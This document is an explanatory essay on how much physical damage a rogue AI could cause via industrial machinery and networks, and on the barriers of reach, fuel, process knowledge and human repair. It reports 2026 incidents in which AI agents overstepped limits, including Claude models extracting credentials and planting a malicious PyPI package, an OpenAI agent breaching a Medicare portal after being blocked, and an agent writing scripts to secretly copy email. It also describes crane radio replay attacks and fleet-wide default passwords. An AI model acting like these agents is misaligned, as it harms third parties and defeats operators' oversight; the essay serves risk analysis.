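# How much physical harm a rogue AI could do through machinery and networks, and what limits it

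## What the question asks and the argument for limits

Rogue software is a program, in current debates usually an AI system, that acts outside what its operators authorised, either to pursue a goal of its own or by mistake. Most of what software does has no direct physical effect, but some programs steer construction machines, open valves in water works and switch power lines. An AI system that gained control of a computer running such programs could therefore knock down a wall or cut off a town's water. People who study AI risk disagree about how much more damage it could do.

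A rogue AI controlling a single bulldozer could flatten houses and kill people in its way, but only in places it could drive to. If it took over a thousand bulldozers of one make through the manufacturer's servers, it could do this in many places at once. If it shut down a water plant, the people harmed might live thirty miles away. Many people's first response is that the harm would be limited because the diesel would run out, someone would cut the power, or a repair crew would arrive. This argument has several parts, and whether it holds depends at least as much on pumps, passwords and fuel tanks as on how clever the AI is.

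### From a command to a moving part

A water system might use a pump to fill a storage tank on a hill, with a sensor in the tank to measure the level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the pump, reads the sensor, starts the pump when the level falls below one mark and stops it when the level rises above another. An operator elsewhere watches the level on a screen and can change the marks or start the pump directly, using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. Engineers call all the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computers.

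A program can do harm here only if its command reaches the controller over a network, the controller drives the motor, and the motor's action affects the water and whoever depends on it. Any of these steps can be blocked. The program may have no route to the pump's network, or the controller may require a password. The pump may also have an interlock, a device or rule that keeps equipment out of a dangerous state whatever command arrives. A float switch near the rim of the tank, on the same circuit as the motor, cuts the current when the water reaches it, and no message to the PLC can override it. An interlock that exists only in the PLC's program is weaker, because an intruder who can rewrite the program can remove it.

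*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control in general as a loop of sensing, decision and intervention, and the pump is a minimal example. An intruder can interfere with the sensing step instead of commanding the motor, because a PLC in perfect working order will overfill the tank if it receives a false level reading.

*The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter essay by Hammer that draws on US government documents, describes a January 2024 attack in Muleshoe, Texas. Attackers guessed the password of a control screen run by a vendor, and a water storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The attack had a physical effect, but only spilled water.

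### Rogue software, misuse and malfunction

People attacked the Muleshoe tank. If they had used an AI system to guess the password, the attack would have been misuse, which means harm by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. In a real case in Mexico, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several government organisations, including a water utility in the Monterrey region. According to the security firm Dragos, as reported in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude independently identified a platform with links to the utility's control systems as a promising target. The attempt to get from that platform into the control systems failed.

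A plain malfunction, such as a broken part or a bad installation, can happen without a hostile person or a program that exceeds its authority. In November 2026 disruptions hit the US Federal Aviation Administration, Microsoft, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible, though he said he was 98 per cent certain that these were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) attributes three of the disruptions to ordinary faults, namely a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

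The line between malfunction and rogue software is unclear, because a program can exceed its authority by accident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separate "misalignment" from "pure malfunctions" and argue that malfunctions would still occur now and then even if researchers solved misalignment. The physical damage can be the same either way, but the distinctions affect what one can learn from a case. Misuse gives an idea of how much skill an AI system can supply to an attack, but almost none of whether it would start one unprompted. When an AI agent strays into a stranger's computers, that is evidence about unprompted action, but perhaps not about machinery. Blackouts, botched installations and human sabotage are the best evidence of what happens to a town after its equipment stops, whatever the cause,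 and how quickly people get it running again. Nobody has yet observed the whole sequence from an AI system's unauthorised decision to serious physical damage, so any estimate has to combine these kinds of evidence.

### What AI agents did without permission in 2026

The first piece, unauthorised action, is no longer in much doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using software tools) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 test runs that the company carried out in response. The company found six runs in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of outside organisations, affecting three organisations in total. The tests were hacking exercises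 in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs the model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
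- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

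Anthropic saw no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own, and regards the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) likewise describes a malfunction through misconfigured test environments. Those descriptions are fair, but nobody had authorised a break-in at the three organisations, which makes this rogue software of the mistaken kind. The account is also Anthropic's own, and talks about an outside review were still going on when the company published it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything, which should worry defenders more than how the incident is labelled.

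OpenAI's Australian case is similar. An agent assigned to research public spending on health care kept going after it was blocked, and on 18 June 2026 it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* notes that this portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems with individual claims and payments. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He also agreed that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's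 email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents.

None of the cases that companies and reporters had made public by late November 2026 had a known physical effect. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists cases from April to October, all of which concern websites, accounts, code or data. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger very seriously, said of such events in November that "so far they're occurring in cyberspace", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article reports that OpenAI also disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

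Perhaps the nearest thing to a physical effect would have come through people. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, but a spam filter caught it before any investigator read it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Officers who believed the tip might have acted on it.

It is unclear how much comfort to take from this record. The agents were looking for test answers and health statistics, and neither search would naturally lead them to machinery such as a pump. Current models can carry out the chain when asked. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an authorised laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models took control of a robotic arm and moved it, after pausing for human approval. The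 list of known breaches is also surely incomplete, since the companies found several of them only by reading old logs. But if an AI system had caused a large physical failure this year, such as cutting off a town's water, people would almost certainly have noticed the failure, though they could have mistaken its cause.

### A scale from one building to extinction

Stix and colleagues propose measuring how bad an event is by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. They reviewed 130 works on AI risk, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Of those 12, two concern the disruption of critical infrastructure and four end in human extinction.

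From these they draw three categories. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm and are easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain in the end, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximal and permanent, extinction being the main example. The line between the first two lies at about $1.4 billion of economic loss, which is the $1 billion threshold for a cyberattack on data in a US government risk assessment of 2011, adjusted for inflation. To place events on one graph the authors convert dollars into a score:

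score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion, and every tenfold increase in cost adds a little under 7 points. The $1.4 billion line scores 62. A bulldozer that destroyed $1 million worth of buildings would score about 41, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, would score about 71.

The same government assessment has a lower threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, $100 million, or about 54 points. Stix and colleagues used the highest threshold available, so an attack on a waterworks could count as a national event for the US government but only as a "Deviation" on their scale. They also used one dollar figure for both axes because they had nothing better, so their graph doesn't show whether a disaster is short or slow. That difference matters a great deal for physical harm, since a bulldozer does most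 of its damage in the first hours, while a failed water supply may kill nobody on the first day but become lethal if it lasts.

So it helps to keep the categories and add a description of how far the harm extends. Large-scale harm here begins at the second row and affects at least a whole city or region through deaths, injuries or the loss of essential services.

| Reach of the harm | Example | Category in Stix and colleagues |
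|---|---|---|
| One building or site | A bulldozer wrecks a house | Deviation |
| A city or region | A city has no running water for weeks | Deviation or Bounded, depending on the cost |
| A country or several | A long national blackout | Bounded |
| Humanity | Extinction | Strict |

### The argument for limits

In the opinion piece *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, states the alarming view: "Anything someone could do on a computer, an AI agent could do." Even if he is right, that leaves open how much anyone can do to the physical world from a computer. The argument for limits is that they can't do very much. The five premises below are a reconstruction of that argument. Several authors supply parts of it, usually while making a narrower point, and the second and fifth premises are mostly common sense about machines.

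1. *Software can reach few dangerous machines.* Most bulldozers need a driver in the cab, and operators of infrastructure have traditionally kept their control networks apart from everything else. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, count such segmented networks among the field's long-standing security assumptions.
2. *A hijacked machine soon stops.* It runs out of fuel, breaks a part that nobody replaces, or reaches ground it can't cross.
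3. *Commanding equipment is not the same as breaking it.* An attacker also needs process knowledge, the engineering understanding of which states would damage a particular plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes this case from roughly forty recent attacks on industrial organisations, of which only a handful reached the machinery.
4. *People restore service before losses grow.* When intruders took over a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the operators disconnected it and went over to manual operation, as Hammer reports: they ran the station by hand.
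5. *The AI depends on people and cannot carry the harm to the end.* People generate its electricity, maintain its data centres and make its spare parts. If it ruins them it ruins itself.

The argument concludes from these points that a rogue AI would do no more harm than rogue humans already do, which is not a trivial amount. Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) contrasts AI agents with human attackers. The agents had filled an obscure German website with messages to one another, while people were sabotaging Germany's electricity supply by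 fairly primitive means.

The premises describe successive barriers to harm, so the argument doesn't necessarily fail if one of them is false. Which barriers matter depends on the harm. The second protects against bulldozers but not against the misuse of a pump, which stays in place and draws its power from the grid. The third is strong against the destruction of equipment but much weaker against a shutdown, because switching a pump off takes far less knowledge than wrecking it. Protection against a shutdown therefore depends almost entirely on the first and fourth premises, which concern whether software can reach the pump and how soon somebody can restart it.

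The fifth premise, dependence on people, gives a reason for restraint only to an AI system that foresees the consequences and cares about its own survival. The agents of 2026 were, by their makers' accounts, clumsily pursuing test answers, and dependence doesn't restrain harm done by accident. It does make it hard to see how an AI could wipe out humanity and keep running without people, but it does little to protect a city from losing its water. Chin and colleagues make the general point that disruption by an AI can cause people to lose control even if the AI doesn't gain control of anything.

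The argument also assumes, though its defenders rarely say so, that the barriers fail separately. A shared flaw, meaning one weakness present in many machines at once, like the one the Aliquippa operators had, could defeat two barriers together. It would put more machines within reach, which weakens the first premise, and it would leave the repair crews in the fourth premise with hundreds of failed stations on the same day.

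Finally, the comparison with rogue humans depends on why human attackers have done limited damage. If the reason is physical constraints such as materials, distance and fuel, an AI system faces the same limit. Help Net Security's explanation is that few attackers have had the years it takes to learn how a plant works. If that is right, the limit on an AI system depends on how scarce that knowledge remains.

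## Which machines software can reach and move

No program, however capable, can move an old bulldozer, because the driver works it with levers that open hydraulic valves and no part of the machine can receive a message. Newer machines vary widely in what a distant program could do with them. On some, it could read the machine's position and perhaps stop the engine from starting. Many cranes and hoists respond to a radio remote, but only from nearby. A few thousand mining trucks and a much smaller number of construction machines can already drive under software control with nobody in the cab.

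### How many machines there are of each kind

Makers of construction equipment often fit their machines with telematics, a modem that reports location, working hours and faults to the maker's or owner's computers. Rogerson (2026), in *Constructions telematics set for 11.5% CAGR, says Berg*, reports an estimate by the research firm Berg Insight that 7.8 million such systems were active in 2024, about 1.1 million of them in Europe. Berg expects 13.4 million by 2029. Some of these systems also let the owner lock a machine remotely to guard against theft. Berg's total includes systems without a lock, so the number of machines that someone could immobilise this way is probably well below 7.8 million. A program that locked every excavator of one make could stop work on a great many building sites at once, but it could not use the lock to drive the machines.

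Far fewer machines can drive themselves. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the number of autonomous haul trucks, the giant dump trucks used in open-pit mines, at 5,684 in July 2026. That count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, so fewer run without a driver. China had 3,843 of the trucks, up from 2,090 in July 2025 and 562 in July 2024, the earlier figures being GlobalData counts reported by Mining Technology. Better counting may explain part of the rise, but the makers' figures also suggest rapid growth. Skillings reports that Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th truck of the largest class and that EACON, a Chinese supplier, claims to have delivered more than 3,000.

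These trucks are still a small minority. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, reports that 4.2 per cent of the main mining machines were autonomous, autonomous-ready or driven remotely by a person, up from less than 1 per cent in 2020. Ten mines had 30 per cent of these machines, and the Baishihu coal mine in China alone had 420 autonomous trucks. The heavy machines that software can drive most completely are mostly in places where they threaten few people. A hijacked haul truck could kill mine workers and wreck other equipment, but it would struggle to get out of the pit, let alone reach a city.

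The available figures for radio remotes are older. *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), a study by the security company Trend Micro, gathered published sales information from 17 vendors. Hetronic had 410,000 systems installed and Cattron had 125,000, while Tele Radio sold 286,000 units in 2016 alone. The vendors count differently, so these numbers can't be added to get a world total, but the total must be well over half a million.

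| Kind of machine | What a distant program could do | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Levers and valves only | Nothing | Outside the counts below |
| Maker's telematics | Track it and, on some models, lock it | 7.8 million in 2024 (Rogerson) |
| Radio remote control | Move it, but only through a transmitter nearby | 535,000 systems from two vendors by 2019 (Andersson and colleagues) |
| Autonomous haul truck | Drive it, after getting into its controls | 5,684 in July 2026, including autonomous-ready trucks (GlobalData) |

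### Cranes and their radio remotes

When a crane operator presses a button on a remote, the remote sends a short coded radio signal, and a receiver on the crane closes the relay that powers the right motor. Andersson and colleagues tested remotes from seven vendors. In all seven, the receiver responded to a recording of an earlier signal as if the operator had pressed the button again. Most car keys prevent this by changing their code with every press. The crane remotes used a fixed code, meant only to keep two remotes on the same site from interfering with each other.

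The team then tried this on working machines, with the owners' permission, and moved full-sized cranes at construction sites, in factories and at transport firms. The crane journalist Campion writes in *Hacking cranes* that the tests took place in Lombardy, in northern Italy, and that the team often gained control within minutes. The researchers write that eight construction sites let them run tests, and their figure is more reliable than those in press reports. 5G Technology World, citing Forbes, gives 14 construction sites, while ConstructConnect gives 14 devices.

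These attacks required someone to be within radio range or to have already left a small transmitter with a mobile connection there. Rogue software would therefore need a person, or possibly a drone, to bring the transmitter to the site. Andersson and colleagues also judged that an intruder could attack by controlling the computer that technicians use to program the remotes. They expected this kind of attack to become more common as makers connected cranes to ordinary computer networks. One vendor told them that several customers had asked to have a computer send commands through the handset in place of a human operator. The handset would then serve as the nearby transmitter, and an intruder would only need access to the computer.

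Most of the seven vendors had issued patches by the time the findings came out, Dark Reading (2019) reports. To install one, a technician has to get to the receiver, usually at the top of the machine, open its case and plug in a cable. The need for a cable also prevents a distant program from rewriting the receiver. The team found one factory crane that had received its radio remote in 2012 and that nobody had touched since. Later in 2019 Greg Young, a Trend Micro vice president, told the trade magazine ENR that few vendors had done anything about older models, which he said would stay in service for another 10 to 20 years. He also said that a newer remote from the crane maker Liebherr uses standard Bluetooth and doesn't have the same weaknesses.

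### Driverless machines outside the mines

In April 2026, Fast Company reported that a drum roller, which compacts soil before building starts, had worked for 30 days without a driver on an airport extension in Austin, Texas. Crewline, a four-person start-up, had fitted an existing roller with cameras and a computer. It says the kit can be installed in about an hour without cutting any wires. A foreman draws the work area on an iPad and presses a button, and the roller goes back and forth at about 3 miles per hour. The contractor reports no accidents and says the machine stood idle for less than one hour a day instead of six. Thirty days on one site is limited evidence of safety, and both companies have an interest in the result.

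Crewline planned to have 100 rollers working by the end of 2026 and to release an autonomous bulldozer in 2027. Its chief executive, Frederik Filz-Reiterdank, says rolling takes little skill, while bulldozer and excavator drivers also read the grading plans and direct where the earth goes. Quarries are also automating. Mining Technology reports that Heidelberg Materials, which makes cement and other building materials, has agreed to put an autonomous system on more than 100 of its trucks over three years.

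Retrofit kits weaken the premise about reach more than one would expect from these small numbers, because they can turn an ordinary roller with nothing in it to hack into a networked robot in an hour. A lack of electronics therefore no longer protects a machine permanently. Crewline's roller also uses AI models in the cloud to help recognise obstacles, so information that affects where it stops comes in over a network.

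Armies have a reason to run machines without a network, since this makes them harder to hack. In a US Army exercise in March 2024, a D7 bulldozer with a removable autonomy kit took part in clearing live mines. Military Embedded Systems' *The military's real AI revolution is happening in the dirt* (2026) claims that such machines run without internet or GPS and are therefore almost immune to hacking. The article reads like the supplier's sales pitch, and the claim goes a little too far, since the Army's kit also allowed remote operation, which needs a communications link. Still, an attacker can't use false messages to control a bulldozer that accepts no messages in the field. Isolation doesn't protect against a fault in the onboard program or tampering before the program was loaded.

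### Emergency stops, geofences and people on site

An emergency stop is most reliable when it works without software. The button breaks the circuit, which stays broken until somebody resets it by hand at the machine. The radio-controlled cranes came close to this. When the stop signal arrived, two safety relays in the receiver cut power to the motors, whatever other commands were coming in. But the restart signal was an ordinary radio command with no extra protection, and in every case Andersson and colleagues could switch the machine back on after its operator had stopped it. They could also keep a crane out of use for as long as they liked by repeating the stop signal.

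A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. A program compares the machine's position with the boundary and halts the machine at the edge. This works well against a navigation error when the rest of the system is healthy. It fails if an intruder can redraw the boundary or falsify the position, because the program will then let the machine leave the intended area. Some crane remotes have a cruder version in which the crane responds only while its handset is close by. Remotes from the vendor Juuko did this with a regular radio signal from the handset, which Andersson and colleagues forged. Other vendors use an infrared beam, which is harder to imitate because it is separate from the radio, but only one of about a dozen cranes that the team looked at on site had it.

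Crewline's roller also has what the company calls an independent safety controller, a second computer that keeps the machine in a safe state by default. If the main computer can reprogram it, the controller has the same weakness as an interlock that exists only in a PLC's code.

A supervisor on site doesn't depend on the machine's software. A roller moving at 3 miles per hour is slow enough that a person can walk away from it, warn everybody else, press the stop button and, if that fails, shut off the fuel. But one person can watch only a few machines, and contractors buy autonomous ones partly because they can't find enough people. Dale Peterson, who runs the security conference where Trend Micro presented the crane work, told Dark Reading in 2019 that radio attacks would become "an even bigger deal" once the human on site was gone. The Austin roller still has a foreman, but if one foreman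 supervised twenty rollers and all of them left their work areas in the same minute, he could probably stop only the nearest few.

### One password for a whole fleet

Many machines would go wrong at once only if they had something in common, such as a password. Until May 2026, every Yarbo robot lawn mower had the same root password, which gives full control of the mower's computer. The mower weighs over 200 pounds, has spinning blades and connects to the internet by Wi-Fi or the mobile network. Owners could not change the password permanently because each software update restored the original, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, worked out that anyone who got into one mower could get into all of them. TechSpot reported that after he gained access to the company's systems, he could view information from about 11,000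 devices, about 5,000 of them in the United States.

Makris told the technology site The Verge, "I can do whatever I want with all the bots." Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* describes a demonstration in which a Verge reporter lay on the ground and Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away, drove the mower onto the reporter's chest. The reporter was unharmed. Makris said pressing the emergency stop would not have helped for long, since a hacker could send another command to turn the mower back on. Trend Micro had found the same weakness in cranes seven years before.

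The company at first defended the remote access as a support feature. After Makris published his report on 7 May, Yarbo (2026) accepted that the core findings were accurate, shut the remote-access channels and reset the passwords. New passwords alone would not have been enough, because any valid login, even an ordinary customer's, could be used to command any mower in the world if the sender knew its serial number, according to the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, maintained by NIST. The mowers sent out their serial numbers in their status messages. Yarbo says it has since given each mower its own credentials and restricted customers to commanding machines they own or have permission to use.

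When every mower has the same password, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the eleven-thousandth with almost no extra work. If each had a different password, the eleven-thousandth would take about as much work as the first. The flaw is also easy to fix across the whole fleet, because Yarbo could send the fix over the internet and only mowers that were offline would miss it. The outcome therefore depends largely on who controls Yarbo's servers at the time.

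Other makers had similar problems in 2026. TechSpot mentions a researcher who reportedly gained control in February of more than 10,000 devices made by DJI, a company best known for its drones. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reports that the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, and that Shark had not fixed this by July, four months after a researcher reported it. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) describes 14 flaws that came to light in September at the mower maker Mammotion, some of which allowed remote control.

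Eleven thousand Yarbo mowers could injure people in many towns on the same afternoon, but the harm would be far from large-scale because most people would get out of the way and the batteries would run down. The case matters because thousands of machines take commands from one company's servers, and heavier machines could be designed the same way. It doesn't show that bulldozer makers have been equally careless about security, but a four-person start-up that fits rollers with autonomy kits is not obviously in a better position to get it right.

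### A flaw behind the factory firewall

A flaw shared by thousands of machines can still be hard to use against more than a few of them at once. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the robot maker Universal Robots disclosed a weakness in PolyScope 5, the operating system of the company's robot arms, which work alongside people in factories. According to Universal Robots' advisory, an intruder who could reach one control interface over a network could run commands on the arm's computer without logging in. The weakness affected all versions before 5.25.1 and scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

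In principle, that is as bad as the mower password, but according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, the interface had to be switched on and the intruder had to be able to reach it. The company says that its arms are not meant to be accessible from the internet and that corporate firewalls normally prevent it. An intruder would therefore have to get into each factory separately, for instance through an office computer on the same network as the robots, whereas the mowers could all be reached through one company's servers.

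When the flaw was disclosed, CISA knew of no attacks that used it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), an entry in a security firm's database last updated on 31 May, lists it as "confirmed to be exploited in the wild". Both could be true if attacks began after the disclosure, but a single database entry is weak evidence that they did.

Hijacking many machines at once requires both a common flaw and a common route to them. Yarbo's mowers had both. The cranes of 2019 shared a flaw but could be reached only by local radio, and the robot arms had a separate route for each factory. Mass hijacking is therefore hardest where machines have separate networks or none, and easiest where a maker keeps a permanent connection to every machine it has sold. Separate networks may protect less against an AI system that can work on many of them at once, and AI models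 did move a robotic arm in Booz Allen's laboratory test. Even then, an arm bolted to its base endangers only the people within its reach.

### Munroe's robot uprising

In his 2012 essay *Robot Apocalypse*, the cartoonist Randall Munroe assumed that every existing machine had been reprogrammed to attack people, with no improvement in technology. Munroe, who had worked on robots at NASA, still expected the uprising to end quickly, mainly because robots break down or get stuck against walls. The essay is partly a joke, but it makes a serious distinction between controlling a machine and being able to aim it.

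Cars are his most careful case. A parked car in 2012 had no means of finding anybody, so it would accelerate blindly and would more probably hit a tree than a person. Cars already on the road would be more dangerous, mainly to the people in them. He estimated their number from the distance Americans drive in a year and an average speed of 30 miles per hour:

3 × 10¹² miles per year / (30 miles per hour × 8,760 hours per year) ≈ 11 million cars

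He rounded this to ten million, and expected a heavy but not decisive toll, since drivers would still have a parking brake and a steering wheel mechanically linked to the wheels. This is now the most outdated step in his argument. The IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities and that driver-assistance systems are spreading quickly in private cars. A driverless taxi has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, so people are no longer protected by the car's inability to see them, and it has no driver to pull the brake. His argument still works for an older car with no cameras in an empty car park.

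He pointed out that factory robots are bolted to the floor and harmless once everyone has left the room. That is still true despite the PolyScope flaw. The laboratory robots he described would have charged at the door and fallen over. Some humanoid robots are now commercial products, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher took full control of one, Unitree's G1, over Bluetooth without a password. But the researcher had to be within Bluetooth range, and taking control of a robot's computer doesn't show that the robot could chase a stranger through a building.

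In his account, phones could do little more than vibrate off a table and land on someone's toes. Phones themselves are no more dangerous today, but they can now control heavier machines. The app for Yarbo's mowers, for example, contained shared connection credentials until the company removed them.

He argued that many military drones would be stuck in their hangars and the rest would soon run out of fuel and missiles. This limits how long drones could operate and has little to do with whether software can reach them. Nuclear weapons worried him more. People have to turn the keys, but computers could give those people false information, and some would act on it. He hoped that the electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, which destroy electronics, would give machines that needed to survive a reason to hold back. This is an early version of the premise that an AI depends on what it would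 destroy.

Munroe's list leaves out bulldozers, pumps and circuit breakers. Nearly all the machines on it would have to go after people to harm them, so people are safer because most of the machines can't see, can't climb or can't leave the building. A water pump can do harm without being able to do any of those things.

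## How long a hijacked machine keeps going

Munroe expected most of his robots to break down or get stuck, and the second premise makes a similar prediction for heavy machinery: a hijacked machine soon stops. People who argue this way tend to mention fuel first. A simple model helps to show how much the fuel matters:

damage = number of machines × damage per hour × working time

A hijacked machine's working time ends when it runs out of fuel, breaks down, gets stuck, or people stop it, whichever happens first. If a bulldozer has fuel for twenty hours but falls into a cellar after two, its working time is two hours. The model treats every hour as equally damaging, which is wrong for some targets but works well enough for a machine that knocks down one building after another.

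### Fuel, grease and repairs

Caterpillar's D11, one of the largest bulldozers in the world, weighs about 107 tonnes. Caterpillar's brochure, *D11 Dozer* (2025), lists 466 gallons of usable fuel and a top forward speed of 7.6 miles per hour. Software could plausibly hijack a D11, because Caterpillar sells a remote-control system for it. The system lets one person manage up to four semi-autonomous bulldozers from a distance, according to Caterpillar's product page, *D11*.

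Caterpillar (2022) published hourly fuel use for its machines, based on telematics data. The hours in the table are each machine's tank capacity divided by its hourly fuel use. The second machine is the 336, a 37.5-tonne excavator according to Caterpillar's *Cat® 336 Excavator*. Its tank capacity is an assumed value, typical of excavators in its class.

| Machine | Usable fuel | Hours at low load | Hours at medium load | Hours at high load |
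|---|---|---|---|---|
| D11 bulldozer | 466 gallons | 30 | 23 | 18 |
| 336 excavator | 160 gallons (assumed) | 33 | 25 | 21 |

These hours assume a full tank and include idling for half the time at low load and a tenth of the time at high load. A hijacked bulldozer might not idle at all. *Fuel Consumption Tables and Load Factor Guides*, which is older and covers the previous D11 model, gives up to about 36 gallons per hour for the heaviest continuous work, such as ripping rock. At that rate a full tank would last 13 hours, and a half-full one six or seven. Thirteen hours at top speed would take the machine nearly 100 miles.

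On a working site, somebody drives a fuel truck up to the bulldozer and connects a hose at ground level. The D11 has an automatic greasing system, but a person has to fill it. Mechanics carry out planned maintenance every 500 hours, which at medium load is about every 22 tanks of fuel. In the brochure's example, the machine moves 5.65 million cubic yards of material in a year and needs 856 hours of maintenance and repair, an average of more than two hours a day. A hijacked fleet would therefore break down if it tried to work for months without mechanics, though maintenance would hardly matter in a rampage of one afternoon.

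A battery-powered bulldozer would run for less time between refills than a diesel one. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and an engine turns perhaps 40 per cent of that into work, so a full tank gives the D11 roughly 7,000 kilowatt-hours of work. Batteries that held as much would weigh something like 40 tonnes, so a practical electric bulldozer would carry far less energy. But if it could dock itself, as robot mowers do, it could keep recharging without a person's help for as long as the charger had power and nobody switched it off.

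### Granby, 4 June 2004

The best evidence of how much damage a bulldozer does in an hour comes from Granby, a small town in Colorado, where Marvin Heemeyer owned a muffler repair shop and had lost a long zoning dispute. He bought a used Komatsu D355A bulldozer for $16,000 and spent about a year and a half armouring it in secret. *Armed man in bulldozer goes on rampage in Colorado town*, a news report from the time, describes the armour as two sheets of half-inch steel with a layer of concrete between them. Shell's *Citizens reflect on June 4, 2004, bulldozer attack in Granby* puts its weight at around 20 tons. CBS News reports that Heemeyer shut himself inside and steered by video cameras, using compressed air to blow dust off the lenses. He therefore saw the town on a screen, much as a remote operator would.

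He set off at about 2.15 in the afternoon and began with the concrete plant next door. Workers there jammed objects into the bulldozer's tracks. The owner shot at it, tried to climb on top and finally rammed it with a front-end loader, but none of this stopped it. The bulldozer then headed into town at about 5 miles per hour. Police fired some 200 rounds at it, and the undersheriff climbed onto the roof and dropped a stun grenade down the exhaust pipe. The bulldozer also pushed aside a scraper, a large earthmoving machine. Members of the Colorado State Patrol later said that the governor had considered a missile strike and decided that the missile might do more damage than the bulldozer. His staff denied that he had considered it.

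Heemeyer damaged or destroyed 13 buildings. Sky-Hi News' *An intro* lists a bank, a hardware store, the town hall, the police department and a former mayor's home among them. People had been inside 11 of the 13 until moments before, including children at a story hour in the town hall's library. Nobody except Heemeyer was hurt. Grand County History credits the evacuation, which police organised on foot and by phoning residents through a reverse-911 system. A county official thought Heemeyer was trying to avoid injuring people, while the sheriff's department credited luck. The department was probably closer to the truth, because Heemeyer had fired at a state trooper and at the loader.

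Heemeyer's bulldozer lasted a little over two hours, although he had packed enough food and water for a week. It stopped in the hardware store. While he was ploughing through the building, somebody parked a scraper behind him so that he couldn't reverse into the street. He kept going forward, and one of the tracks dropped into a small basement he hadn't known about. He shot himself in the cab. The radiator was already leaking, and Firehouse's *Colorado Fire Station Smashed Along With Several Buildings In Bulldozer Rampage* reports that the machine had been losing hydraulic fluid, so it would probably have broken down soon anyway.

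Denver Gazette's *LOOKING BACK* (2025) puts the damage from the Granby bulldozer rampage at $7 million in a town of 1,749 people, or about $4,000 per resident. The rampage lasted two hours and seven minutes, so the damage averaged $3.3 million per hour. CBS News' *It's Been 15 Years Since The Granby Bulldozer Rampage* gives $5 million and 90 minutes, which works out to the same rate. In 2025 prices, the rate is about $5.6 million per hour and the larger total is about $12 million.

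### Stolen tanks and a stolen loader

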